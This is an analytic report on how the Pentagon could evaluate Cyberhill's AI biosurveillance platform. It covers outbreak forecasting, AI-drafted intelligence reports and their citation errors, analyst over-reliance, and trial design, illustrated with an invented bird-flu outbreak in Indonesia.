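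Other AI methods have mixed records. A model that adapts image-generation techniques to forecasting came ninth of 17 in FluSight's 2022–23 season, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). In 2024–25 an improved version had the best raw score of 36 models but ranked eleventh on relative WIS. A model's raw average can look better if it skipped difficult places or weeks, which may explain some of the difference. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* describes a machine-learning method that used older records of flu-like illness to compensate for scarce hospital data. The method came fourth of 20 teams in 2022–23 and second of 20 in 2023–24.

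Jafari and colleagues compared 17 models on US flu data and found that language models adapted to predict the numbers directly were less accurate than models designed for numerical data. A combination of several pretrained numerical models did best. Training models on other data first helped most for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, especially when those data covered a closely related measure, such as flu hospitalisations.

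In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini estimates how people will change their contacts as hospital admissions rise, and an epidemic model then calculates the effect. This addresses a weakness of SEIR, which normally assumes that people behave the same way throughout an outbreak. But the study tested its forecasts on autumn 2020, and GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, was trained on text written after that wave. Its estimates may therefore partly reflect what it learned about the lockdown, rather than an ability to predict behaviour. A fair test would use an outbreak that happened after the model's training ended.

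Agents could also take over some of the analyst's routine work. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an autonomous agent platform for early warning of infectious disease, and *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a group of agents that builds epidemic models, runs them and writes up the results. Such tools could let a small Pentagon team examine many more scenarios, but they would not show whether Indonesian poultry workers are infecting their families.

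### How far ahead forecasts stay useful

Forecasts of a familiar disease with good hospital data are most useful one or two weeks ahead. The UK Health Security Agency forecasts COVID-19 and flu admissions 14 days ahead, and *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that the agency's forecasts matched the observed uncertainty well. Forecasts for weeks three and four can still help, but Mathis found that accuracy fell as teams forecast further ahead, and the actual values fell outside their 95% intervals more often.

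Late data shorten the useful part of a forecast. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveillance typically runs one to two weeks behind events. If the data are ten days old, a two-week forecast covers only the next four days. The system in the paper adds Google search trends to reduce the delay, but search data can be badly misleading, as Google Flu Trends showed.

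The CDC launched a new forecasting site in October 2026. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the agency says the site identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous methods at the state level, and up to a week and a half earlier in local communities. If that holds up over the winter, it would improve one of the weakest parts of current forecasting. Users will also need to know how often the peaks it identifies turn out to be false.

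Forecasts made several months ahead can realistically give only broad expectations. In the respiratory season that followed CDC's August 2025 outlook, the combined peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not follow the expected course, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. An outlook with that accuracy is good enough for ordering supplies but not for choosing the week of a deployment.

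Analysts could not forecast this far ahead in a new outbreak abroad, because they would have neither years of data from past seasons nor regular hospital counts. For the poultry farm, even a two-week forecast would be mostly guesswork until investigators knew whether the disease was spreading between people. The platform would be more useful if analysts could change the assumptions and rerun the model whenever new information arrived.

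## Turning the analysis into reports for commanders

Commanders rarely have time to read six news articles and an epidemic model, so they rely on analysts to do it for them. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a US counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work in general as this kind of delegation. Cyberhill's fourth AI function, which drafts reports, would hand part of the analysts' job to software.

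By Sunday, November 15, in the invented example, the district health office has published its first test results from the farm in Sukamaju. A useful report would answer five questions for the commander:

- What has happened? Nineteen workers at one farm are ill. Two of the four whom doctors tested have influenza A, a group of viruses that includes bird flu and much ordinary seasonal flu.
- How sure are the analysts? They think it likely that the workers caught the virus from chickens, but the laboratory won't know the exact type until November 17.
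- Which units are exposed? A US ship with 300 people aboard will reach a port 40 km away on November 21.
- What can the commander do? The ship can use another port, or keep to its plan and ban visits to farms and live poultry markets.
- By when? The ship needs three days' notice to change ports, so the commander has until November 18.

The deadline is the most useful part here because the laboratory result will arrive a day before it, so the commander loses nothing by waiting for the result. If the report gave only the probability of bird flu, the commander might change port needlessly.

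### The intelligence agencies' standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has two directives on written analysis. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the reasoning in a report, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers the citations. They bind the intelligence agencies and any other offices the government designates. A military public-health office may fall outside them, but they are still a good checklist for Cyberhill's AI drafts, which the company calls "intelligence products".

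Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, timely and free of political influence, and to draw on all available information. It also sets nine more specific standards:

| A report should | In the Sukamaju example |
|---|---|
| Describe how good its sources are | The count of nineteen comes from one local newspaper |
| Explain its uncertainty | Nobody knows the type of influenza yet |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The positive tests are information, while the link to chickens is a judgment |
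| Consider alternatives | The workers may have seasonal flu, and something else may have killed the chickens |
| Address what the reader has to decide | The ship may need another port |
| Argue clearly, with the main message first | The report opens with the risk to the ship |
| Explain what has changed | Friday's report had no test results |
| Make accurate judgments and not avoid difficult ones | Analysts give a probability instead of writing that bird flu "cannot be ruled out" |
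| Use visuals where they help | A map shows the farm, the port and the ship's route |

The directive also defines common words for probability. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. A language model may write "likely" simply because the word often appears in similar sentences. The platform could prevent this by asking the analyst for a percentage and inserting the matching word.

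Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, a rule that software could easily check.

Directive 206 has four main requirements for sources:

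- A numbered citation for each source that the text names or that a judgment depends on, with enough detail for a reader to find it.
- The most original source available. For the farm, that means the newspaper that broke the story and not one of the five websites that copied it.
- A description of anything that affects the source's quality, such as bias or age.
- A saved copy of any source that may change or disappear, such as a web page, for at least a year.

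In an emergency, analysts can send a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows 64-fold in that time, so a commander would have to act long before seeing the sources. Software that records each source as it drafts could make this exception mostly unnecessary, which is one of the better arguments for Cyberhill's approach.

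The directive also lets officials remove citations from less classified versions of a report. An ally or a ship's doctor might then receive the conclusions with no way to check them.

A further standard, from December 2024, covers how analysts should cite AI tools, Federal News Network reported. According to a guide by Pangea Research, readers need details such as the model version and the prompt, because either can change the result. A citation should also note any changes an intermediary made to the original data. Machine translation is arguably such a change, so the sentence about nineteen workers should credit the newspaper for the fact and name the translation software.

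### How the software would draft a report

Cyberhill hasn't explained how its software writes reports. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes from documents that a search has just found, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. A typical version works like this:

1. The software divides each document into short passages and numbers them.
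2. An analyst requests a report on Sukamaju, and a search finds the most relevant passages.
3. The model receives those passages with a report template and instructions to put a passage number after every claim.
4. Ordinary code turns the numbers into links and rejects any number that matches no stored passage.
5. The analyst checks the draft, edits it and approves it.

The search may miss the health office's notice, perhaps because the notice names the district but not the village. The draft would then leave out the test results, even if all its citations were correct. The model may also add something from its training, or merge two passages into a claim that neither supports.

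To be traceable, each claim needs a link to the exact passage that supports it. A link to a forty-page bulletin is much less useful. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 online workers marked errors in short summaries, but experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspected that the workers had marked correct statements as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in a long source.

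The link must also lead to the original text beside its translation. If a number was mistranslated, a checker who sees only the English version will find the same wrong number there as in the report and approve the claim.

Later edits can break the link between a sentence and its source without anyone noticing. An analyst might approve the phrase "may have bird flu", and an editor might then shorten it to "has bird flu", leaving the citation and the approval in place. The platform should keep both versions with the editors' names, and withdraw the approval whenever someone changes the sentence.

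Statements that something hasn't happened need different treatment because there may be no passage to link to. If analysts write "there are no reports of illness at the port" because they found none, the platform could link to a record of the sources, languages and dates their search covered.

### Checking one paragraph

Here is an invented AI draft, with its citations in the second column:

| Sentence in the draft | Cited passage | Verdict |
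|---|---|---|
| Nineteen workers at a poultry farm in Sukamaju have had fever and a cough since November 9. | The newspaper, published on Thursday, November 12, reports that nineteen workers have been ill with these symptoms "since Monday". | Supported |
| Tests have confirmed bird flu in two of them. | The health office reports influenza A in two of four samples, with the type still unknown. | Overstated |
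| Nobody at the port is ill. | The newspaper story doesn't mention the port. | Unsupported |

The second sentence is probably the most dangerous. Its link leads to a genuine laboratory notice about the right two patients, so a hurried analyst could easily approve it. A correct version would read, "Tests have found influenza A in two of four workers, but the type is unknown."

The third sentence may turn out to be true. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, scores whether a claim is true separately from whether its citation supports it, so later evidence for the claim doesn't improve the citation's score. The Pentagon should keep the same two scores, because an analyst who already knows that a claim is true may not notice that its citation doesn't support it.

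### How often AI citations fail

AI models are much better at finding relevant pages than at describing them correctly. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models answer 130 research questions using web searches, then compared the models' claims with the pages cited for them. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

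An AI model marked the claims, after the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. It failed any claim it was uncertain about. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failed sentences may be ones the citation was not meant to cover. The true error rate could therefore be lower. Cyberhill's task may also be easier, since its software could work from a fixed collection of documents.

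When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may cope better with more searching, but for now it seems wise to draft each part of an outbreak report from a few carefully chosen documents.

Medical citations have similar problems. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but the share that fully supported the claim they were cited for was 41% for DeepSeek-V4, 30% for Qwen3.6 and 4% for GLM-5.1. Many others gave partial support. The AI judges that rated the citations read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any evidence in the rest of a paper.

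Relying on another language model to catch these mistakes would be risky. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged whether 100 references, half of them genuine, were valid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the genuine references. Cyberhill can avoid this problem because simple code can check whether a cited document exists in its database, but checking whether the document supports the claim is harder.

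Small error rates add up over a whole report. If each of ten claims independently has a 97% chance of being right, about 74% of reports (0.97^10) would be free of errors. To raise that to 95%, each claim would need to be right about 99.5% of the time. At 77%, the best score Onweller and colleagues found, only about 7% of ten-claim reports would be free of errors.

In practice, errors aren't independent, because one bad translation can make several claims wrong. Fewer reports would then contain errors, but those reports would contain more of them. Some claims also matter more than others. The choice of port depends mainly on the type of virus, the ship's arrival date and the notice it needs, so an analyst with two minutes should check those three.

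### Whether analysts catch the mistakes

Army officials say a person will always be involved in the analysis. If analysts caught 80% of the errors, the share of ten-claim reports without a mistake would rise from 74% to about 94%, but they may well catch fewer.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. No group worked without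 AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. Half the images had a time limit. AI improved the estimates overall, but about 7% of the time an expert gave up a correct estimate because of bad advice. The time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

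Trust built on a run of correct answers can be dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Cyberhill's software might similarly be right about seasonal flu for months before it misjudges a new disease.

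*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no over-reliance in the studies where experts did tasks resembling their real work. Many of the studies that found a stronger effect used online workers with little reason to be careful. Military analysts may therefore do better than those workers, but the radiologists were also experts at a familiar task.

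Several practices seem likely to help:

- Analysts can write down their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes extra time, so the Pentagon might reserve it for reports that could change a deployment.
- The platform can make corrections easy. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a claim should take no more clicks than accepting it.
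- The supporting passage can appear beside each claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a study in which people rarely clicked on source links. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers faster when highlighting showed the supporting facts, though the paper also warns that misleading citations can win false trust.
- The software can point out doubtful claims. As *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes, ordinary citations don't show readers which statements are most likely to be wrong.
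- Managers can tell analysts the system's measured error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers who believed that 3% of drafts had errors, when the true figure was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Those who knew the true rate always checked something. The reviewers were apparently AI models, so this is only suggestive for people.

Analysts also need to look for what a draft leaves out. An analyst could spend ten minutes checking ten claims and never learn that the search had missed a laboratory notice.

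### One picture for everyone

Cyberhill promises the armed forces a "unified picture of biological risk". Without one, the fleet's doctors might see nineteen cases on their screen while headquarters sees more than 100, because its software counted each copied article as a new outbreak. The two would then waste time arguing over the number instead of discussing the ship.

Disconnected systems can also lead to deaths. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an investigation into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. The investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that military systems had failed to exchange information. A shared platform could help with the exchange of information, but people could still miss notes on it.

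The risk is that one mistake reaches everyone who receives the report. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake.

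The story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. If it is accurate, the standard format probably made the chatbot's mistake look like the work of several careful people. Cyberhill's platform would also turn AI output into official-looking reports and could distribute them faster.

Agreement between offices would also become weaker evidence. Suppose three offices each have a 10% chance of misreading the situation in Sukamaju. If they work independently, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. If they all accept the same AI-written paragraph, and it has the same 10% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong 10% of the time. A commander who hears the same answer from three offices has no way to tell whether they reached it independently.

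It would be safer for the offices to share evidence without having to agree on a conclusion. All of them could see the newspaper story, the laboratory notice and the ship's schedule, and two could write separate assessments before any costly decision. Directive 203 already requires analysts to tell their readers about significant disagreements between offices, which a single screen with one risk rating could easily hide.

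A shared platform can record who opened a report and send them a correction if it turns out to be false, while old copies of an emailed report may circulate for weeks.

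## Testing whether the platform works

Cyberhill planned to test its prototype in simulated threat environments. The company said the tests would measure "real-time decision support and operational readiness", but these terms are vague without numerical criteria. Searches in early December 2026 found no test results from the company or the Pentagon. The tests may have taken place in private, since a list of outbreaks the software missed would help an enemy.

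A fair trial would compare analysts using the platform with equally skilled analysts using their current tools, including Google's Gemini, which the Pentagon has already adopted. If the comparison group lacked Gemini, the platform would get credit for translations and summaries that analysts can already produce with it.

The organisers should assign analysts to the two groups at random, because volunteers are likely to be keener on new software than their colleagues. Halfway through, the groups can swap tools, so that everyone uses both but nobody sees the same outbreak twice. Analysts also need a few weeks of practice with the platform before scoring begins. Cyberhill's engineers shouldn't help the analysts during the trial unless they will also be available every day afterwards.

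### Fixing the measures beforehand

The more measures a trial uses, the more likely a useless platform is to look good on at least one of them by luck. If each of six independent measures has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. The organisers should therefore write down the definitions, the targets and the most important measure before anyone sees a result.

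| Measure | Definition | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of warning gained | Days between one group's warning to a commander and the other group's warning about the same outbreak | Counting a flag on an analyst's screen as a warning |
| Outbreaks missed | Share of outbreaks on an independent list for which a group sent no warning by an agreed date | Leaving out outbreaks that neither group noticed |
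| False alerts per analyst per day | Alerts that needed no action, divided by the number of analysts on duty and the number of days | Disagreement over accurate reports of harmless events |
| Time to a usable report | Hours from the first public sign of an outbreak to a report that an independent reviewer accepts | Stopping the clock when the AI finishes its draft |
| Share of claims correctly sourced | Share of a random sample of claims that the cited passages fully support | Counting every link that works |
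| Decisions changed | Share of cases in which commanders choose differently with the platform group's report than with the other group's | Counting every change as an improvement |

If the workers in the invented Sukamaju outbreak turn out to have seasonal flu, the organisers could end up in the same argument over false alarms as the officials behind BioWatch, the air-testing programme. They can avoid this by defining a false alarm in advance as an alert that needed no action.

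Decisions are the hardest to score. A commander who keeps a ship out of a port because of possible bird flu may have made a sensible choice even if the laboratory later finds seasonal flu. Doctors and military planners could judge each decision by what the commander knew at the time, without knowing which group wrote the report.

The Department of Homeland Security asked companies about several of these matters in its 2026 *Request for Information Biosurveillance and Biological Detection Capabilities*. The document includes questions about false positives, false negatives, field tests and how long a system takes to get from first detection to enough confidence to act. Cyberhill could reasonably answer the same questions in public, at least in summary.

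DHS has had trouble measuring the work of its National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines information on human, animal and plant health from across the government. GAO's *National Biosurveillance Integration Center Has Taken Steps to Address Challenges* (2023) found that none of the quantitative measures in the centre's five-year plan had a numerical target. The centre was supposed to judge one objective by the "percent improvement" that DHS offices reported in a survey, but the 2023 survey had no question that could produce the figure.

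Officials at 11 of 12 federal agencies told GAO that they used the centre's products, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they learned of any outbreak sooner. The centre also checks how many customers open its emails, which is an even weaker sign of usefulness. Cyberhill could easily produce similar figures from the platform's login records, but the Pentagon should not accept them as evidence that the platform works.

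### Replaying past outbreaks

A replay gives analysts old reports in the order they first appeared, as if the events were happening now. It should include weeks without an outbreak, so that analysts can't assume every case contains one. It must also use the data as it stood on each date, without later corrections.

The Pentagon ran a good example of such a test in 2003 under Bio-ALIRT, a programme sponsored by its research agency, DARPA, to detect biological attacks early. *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation*, by Siegrist and Pavlin, describes the test, which ran algorithms on real clinic and prescription records from five US metropolitan areas. Five teams received 14 months of data in which the organisers had marked two outbreaks. They then had to find the outbreaks in another nine months of unmarked data.

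A separate group of medical specialists and epidemiologists, who could not compete, decided when outbreaks of respiratory and stomach illness had occurred and estimated when health officials would have recognised each one. The organisers compared the algorithms at fixed false-alarm rates, so no team could win simply by raising more alerts.

The best algorithms found all the outbreaks, often on the day they began, with one false alert every two weeks. On average, they found outbreaks more than 18 days before the estimated date of official recognition.

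That result is impressive, but the 18 days were measured against an estimate. Nobody asked the local health authorities whether they had considered these events outbreaks, or when they had noticed them. The organisers also set the alert thresholds by counting false alerts in periods they already knew to be free of outbreaks, knowledge a live user would not have.

A low rate of false alerts adds up across many places. The rate of one every two weeks applied separately to each city and each kind of illness, so five cities and two kinds of illness would produce five false alerts a week. Tracking the same two kinds of illness at 300 military bases would produce 300 a week. The test used routine patient counts, so the Pentagon would need a new replay for news and other public reports.

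Siegrist and Pavlin's way of scoring delays is worth copying. Suppose one system detects three of five outbreaks, after 2, 3 and 4 days, and another detects all five, after 2, 3, 4, 10 and 16 days. Averaging only the outbreaks each system found gives delays of 3 and 7 days, so the system that missed two outbreaks looks better. Bio-ALIRT instead treated a missed outbreak as infinitely late and used the median delay. Both systems then score 4 days, so the organisers still need to report missed outbreaks separately.

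### Outbreaks the model has already read about

A language model tested on a past outbreak may already have learned how that outbreak ended, like GPT-4o mini in the study of autumn 2020. The Bio-ALIRT teams didn't have this problem. If tested on news from Wuhan in December 2019, a model trained on later text could identify the first cluster of pneumonia as a grave threat even if it were bad at recognising new outbreaks.

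Telling the model to ignore later events is a poor safeguard, because nobody can confirm that it has done so. Changing the names and dates may help a little, but the model would probably still recognise a cluster of pneumonia around a seafood market.

The safer method is to use only outbreaks that began after the model's training data ends. If the data ends in January 2026 and the replay is held in December, about ten months of outbreaks are available. The organisers must also block live web searches and remove later facts from the platform's knowledge graph. Analysts may also remember the outbreaks, so the replay should favour ones that received little attention or occurred outside the regions they normally cover.

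This makes it hard to collect enough cases. Whenever Cyberhill switches to a newer model, some of the usable outbreaks will be in that model's training data. The Pentagon could keep an older model for testing, but then nobody would have tested the newer model that analysts use.

Replaying some older outbreaks as well would give a rough idea of how much the model's memory helps. If the platform caught 95% of the older outbreaks and 75% of the newer ones, 75% would be the better guide to future performance. Memory might not explain the whole gap, since the newer outbreaks could be smaller or have less news coverage.

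Another solution is to invent outbreaks and insert reports of them into a stream of real news. This also allows tests of deliberate attacks, which are too rare to provide many past cases. DARPA used prepared data in a 2026 contest on tracing the source of biological threats. DARPA said Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assembled the data to resemble realistic cases, so competitors needed no pathogens or sensitive information. The agency reported that the best methods were "orders of magnitude" better than current tools, but they could perform differently on real cases.

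Invented cases can be too easy, because real local news is full of missing dates, copied mistakes and place names that several villages share. Articles written by a language model may also be unusually easy for the platform to process, because its own model was trained on similar text. People who know the local press should write at least some of the test articles.

BioWatch was much harder to test because officials could not release dangerous germs in a city. They used test chambers and harmless substitutes instead. They said BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that the computer studies they cited didn't incorporate the results of the equipment tests. The Pentagon has less excuse for weak evidence about Cyberhill's platform, because testers can insert a false news story into a test system without harming anyone.

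### Homeland Security's biothreat prize

DHS is now using a contest to test AI for detecting biological threats. *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026) offers $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that find known and unknown threats in environmental metagenomic data. These data contain the mixed genetic material of everything in a sample, such as all the microbes in a bottle of sewage.

*DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) describes a contest that moves from written proposals to prototypes and then to a final blinded test. Competitors must explain their results and give a confidence score for each. A well-designed blinded test stops competitors from adjusting their software to fit the answers. The confidence scores let the organisers check whether results with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

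On November 17, DHS announced eight finalists, including teams from Rice University and the biodefence company Valthos. Cyberhill was not among them. According to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026), the second stage is under way, and up to three teams will receive up to $75,000 each and advance to the final stage, which has a grand prize of up to $450,000. The results will be useful for finding pathogens in sewage, but they won't show whether software can interpret an Indonesian newspaper. The Pentagon could use the same three-stage format to test that.

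An earlier DHS prize, the Hidden Signals Challenge, also sought early-warning systems that combined different kinds of data. The judges chose its five finalists in 2018 for qualities such as impact, feasibility and originality, according to DrivenData (2018). Those are sensible criteria for choosing a proposal, but one that does well on all of them can still lead to software that misses outbreaks.

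Badly chosen scores can also distort a contest. The Pentagon once offered $1 million for identifying species in large amounts of raw DNA data and received 103 entries. Yandell reported that participants complained the scoring encouraged manipulation. If a trial of Cyberhill's platform scored only the outbreaks it caught, the platform could score well by flagging nearly everything.

### What a small trial can prove

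Even if the platform catches every outbreak in a replay of 30, its true miss rate could be almost 10%. If the miss rate is p and the outbreaks are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^30. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so the replay can rule out only miss rates above that at 95% confidence.

| Outbreaks tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
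|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Bio-ALIRT scored its algorithms on 15 outbreaks, so a perfect result would fall in the first row of the table. Siegrist and Pavlin acknowledge that 15 was too few to test whether the differences between algorithms were statistically significant. Missing even one outbreak out of 30 would raise the platform's highest plausible miss rate to about 15%.

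Comparing two groups usually takes even more cases. Suppose analysts catch 80% of outbreaks with their current tools and 90% with the platform. A trial would need about 200 outbreaks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Giving both groups the same outbreaks could reduce that number, but probably not to 30.

A trial can measure time savings much more quickly. If reports average six hours with present tools and four with the platform, and the times typically vary by about three hours, around 35 reports in each group would be enough to detect the difference. False alerts are also easy to count because there are so many. At 100 a day, a trial would record 3,000 in a month.

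The first results are therefore likely to concern speed and workload, while evidence on missed outbreaks may take years to collect. A press release could truthfully state that analysts wrote reports a third faster even if nobody knew whether they were missing more outbreaks. The Pentagon should publish the number of test outbreaks alongside any such claim, even if it keeps their details secret.

The type of outbreak matters as well as the number. Testing the platform on thirty outbreaks of seasonal flu would provide little evidence of whether it can detect a new disease or a deliberate release of anthrax. The organisers should choose a mix of types in advance and report the misses for each, though the figures for the rarest types will be very uncertain.

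### Running live beside existing tools

The platform should next process real data every day while the Pentagon continues to rely on its existing tools. Analysts in the trial would write warnings and lock them with a date and time, but not send them to commanders. Weeks later, an independent panel could compare both groups' warnings with laboratory results and official announcements.

A live run can expose faults that a replay of tidy historical data would hide. A newspaper may change its website in a way that cuts off the supply of articles, or a clinic may send its data three days late. Analysts also get tired and go on leave. A six-month run would reveal some of these problems, but a full year would be better because many diseases are seasonal.

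Even if each of the four AI functions in Cyberhill's platform scored well separately, only a test of the whole chain would show whether they work together. If each function worked correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work in only about 81% of cases. In 2021, GAO identified uncertainty about combining technologies as a challenge for the planned replacement for BioWatch, and said it could lead to false alarms.

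Despite the rule against acting on the output, the trial group must tell the regular analysts if it finds a serious threat that they have missed. The organisers can record the time first and count the case as a success for the platform. Otherwise, the groups should not exchange information, because a tip from one would make the other look faster than it was.

Nobody will have a complete list of the outbreaks that occurred, but the overlap between the two groups' findings gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose the existing tools find 50 outbreaks and the platform finds 40, including 32 that both find, for a combined 58. If the two groups work independently, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 32, or about 62, which leaves about four that neither found. The true total is probably higher, because both groups read many of the same newspapers and are likely to miss the same events.

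DHS already tests detection equipment side by side in real conditions. Julie Brewer, a senior official in its science directorate, said boxes in the New York subway usually contain about 16 detection technologies under evaluation. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS wants to add test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle. Every device in a box samples the same air, and the Pentagon could get much the same benefit by giving Cyberhill's platform and its rivals identical streams of news and clinic data.

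### Exercises with analysts and commanders

Earlier warning helps only if someone acts on it. GAO noted that the number of lives saved by a proposed BioWatch upgrade would depend partly on how quickly people responded. HSToday, summarising GAO's 2015 review of the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, described the effect of earlier detection as uncertain. Exercises can test how people respond to a warning without putting a real mission at risk.

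In an exercise based on Sukamaju, several commanders would each decide whether a ship should change port. Half would receive a report from analysts using the platform, and the other half from analysts using current tools. The organisers would record what each commander decided, when, and what the choice would cost. The workers would have bird flu in some versions and seasonal flu in others, so commanders could not do well by always changing port.

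The organisers should also plant mistakes in the drafts, such as an overstated test result in one and a missing laboratory notice in another. If analysts catch the overstatement but not the omission, Cyberhill will know that the analysts need more help finding missing evidence.

The exercises should also include deliberate attempts to break the system. GAO recommends testing for vulnerabilities early, and DHS asked companies for systems that can cope with manipulation by an adversary. The organisers could insert twenty false articles about an epidemic near a port, or cut off the news from one country without telling the analysts.

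People behave differently in exercises because they expect something to happen. An analyst who knows the exercise will last two days will probably be more alert than one in the fifth month of a quiet year. Exercises will also involve too few commanders for precise statistics. Their results are better for finding serious faults than for estimating how often the platform will improve a decision.

### When to field, extend or stop

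The Pentagon should set the conditions for each outcome before the trial starts. The thresholds below are examples, and the right ones depend on staffing and on how much harm a missed outbreak would cause.

| Measure | Field the platform | Extend the trial | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of warning | A median gain of at least one day, with chance an unlikely explanation | A gain that could be due to chance | Warnings clearly later than with present tools |
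| Outbreaks missed | No more than the comparison group in at least 60 cases, with no serious outbreak missed by the platform group alone | Too few cases to judge | Clearly more than the comparison group |
| False alerts | At most 20 per analyst per day | 21 to 60, and falling | More than 60, with no way to cut them without missing more outbreaks |
| Time to a usable report | At least a third shorter | Somewhat shorter | No shorter once analysts have corrected the draft |
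| Claims correctly sourced | At least 99.5% after an analyst's check | 97% to 99.5%, with causes that Cyberhill can fix | Below 97% after attempts to fix the causes |
| Decisions | Better, according to reviewers who don't know which tools analysts used | No clear difference | Worse |

At three minutes each, 20 false alerts would take an hour of an analyst's day. The target for sources is high because small error rates add up over a whole report. To show that the platform meets it, testers would have to check roughly 600 claims without finding a mistake, or more if they find a few.

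The platform could be worth buying even if it failed some tests. If it gave no earlier warning but halved the time needed to write accurate reports, analysts could use the extra hours to investigate more alerts. The Pentagon could also field only part of the platform. If ServiceNow's software for tracking alerts were ready but the AI-written reports were still too unreliable, analysts could use the software and write the reports themselves. Once the platform is in use, any new AI model should go through at least a short replay before analysts depend on it.

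An extension makes sense when the results are promising but based on too few cases, or when Cyberhill has found a specific fault that it can fix. The extension should have an end date. The Biosurveillance Ecosystem, the Pentagon's earlier attempt at a similar platform, shows how long such work can continue. DHS took over sole development in 2018, but by June 2023 only the communication features worked, according to GAO. Officials blamed the pandemic, reorganisations and a contract with too few resources.

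Even if Cyberhill's software works as promised, the Pentagon should stop the project if analysts do equally well with their present tools at lower cost. DHS faced a similar choice over an automated version of BioWatch that was supposed to cut detection time from as much as 36 hours to less than six. In 2012, GAO advised DHS to reconsider the need for the system and the alternatives before continuing. DHS agreed to reconsider, but planned to continue performance testing meanwhile. It cancelled the project in April 2014, after it had difficulties with testing and concluded from an analysis that the system offered too little benefit for the cost. The Pentagon can make a similar comparison early and cheaply by giving a few analysts Gemini alongside their existing tools and seeing how much of the platform's job they can already do.
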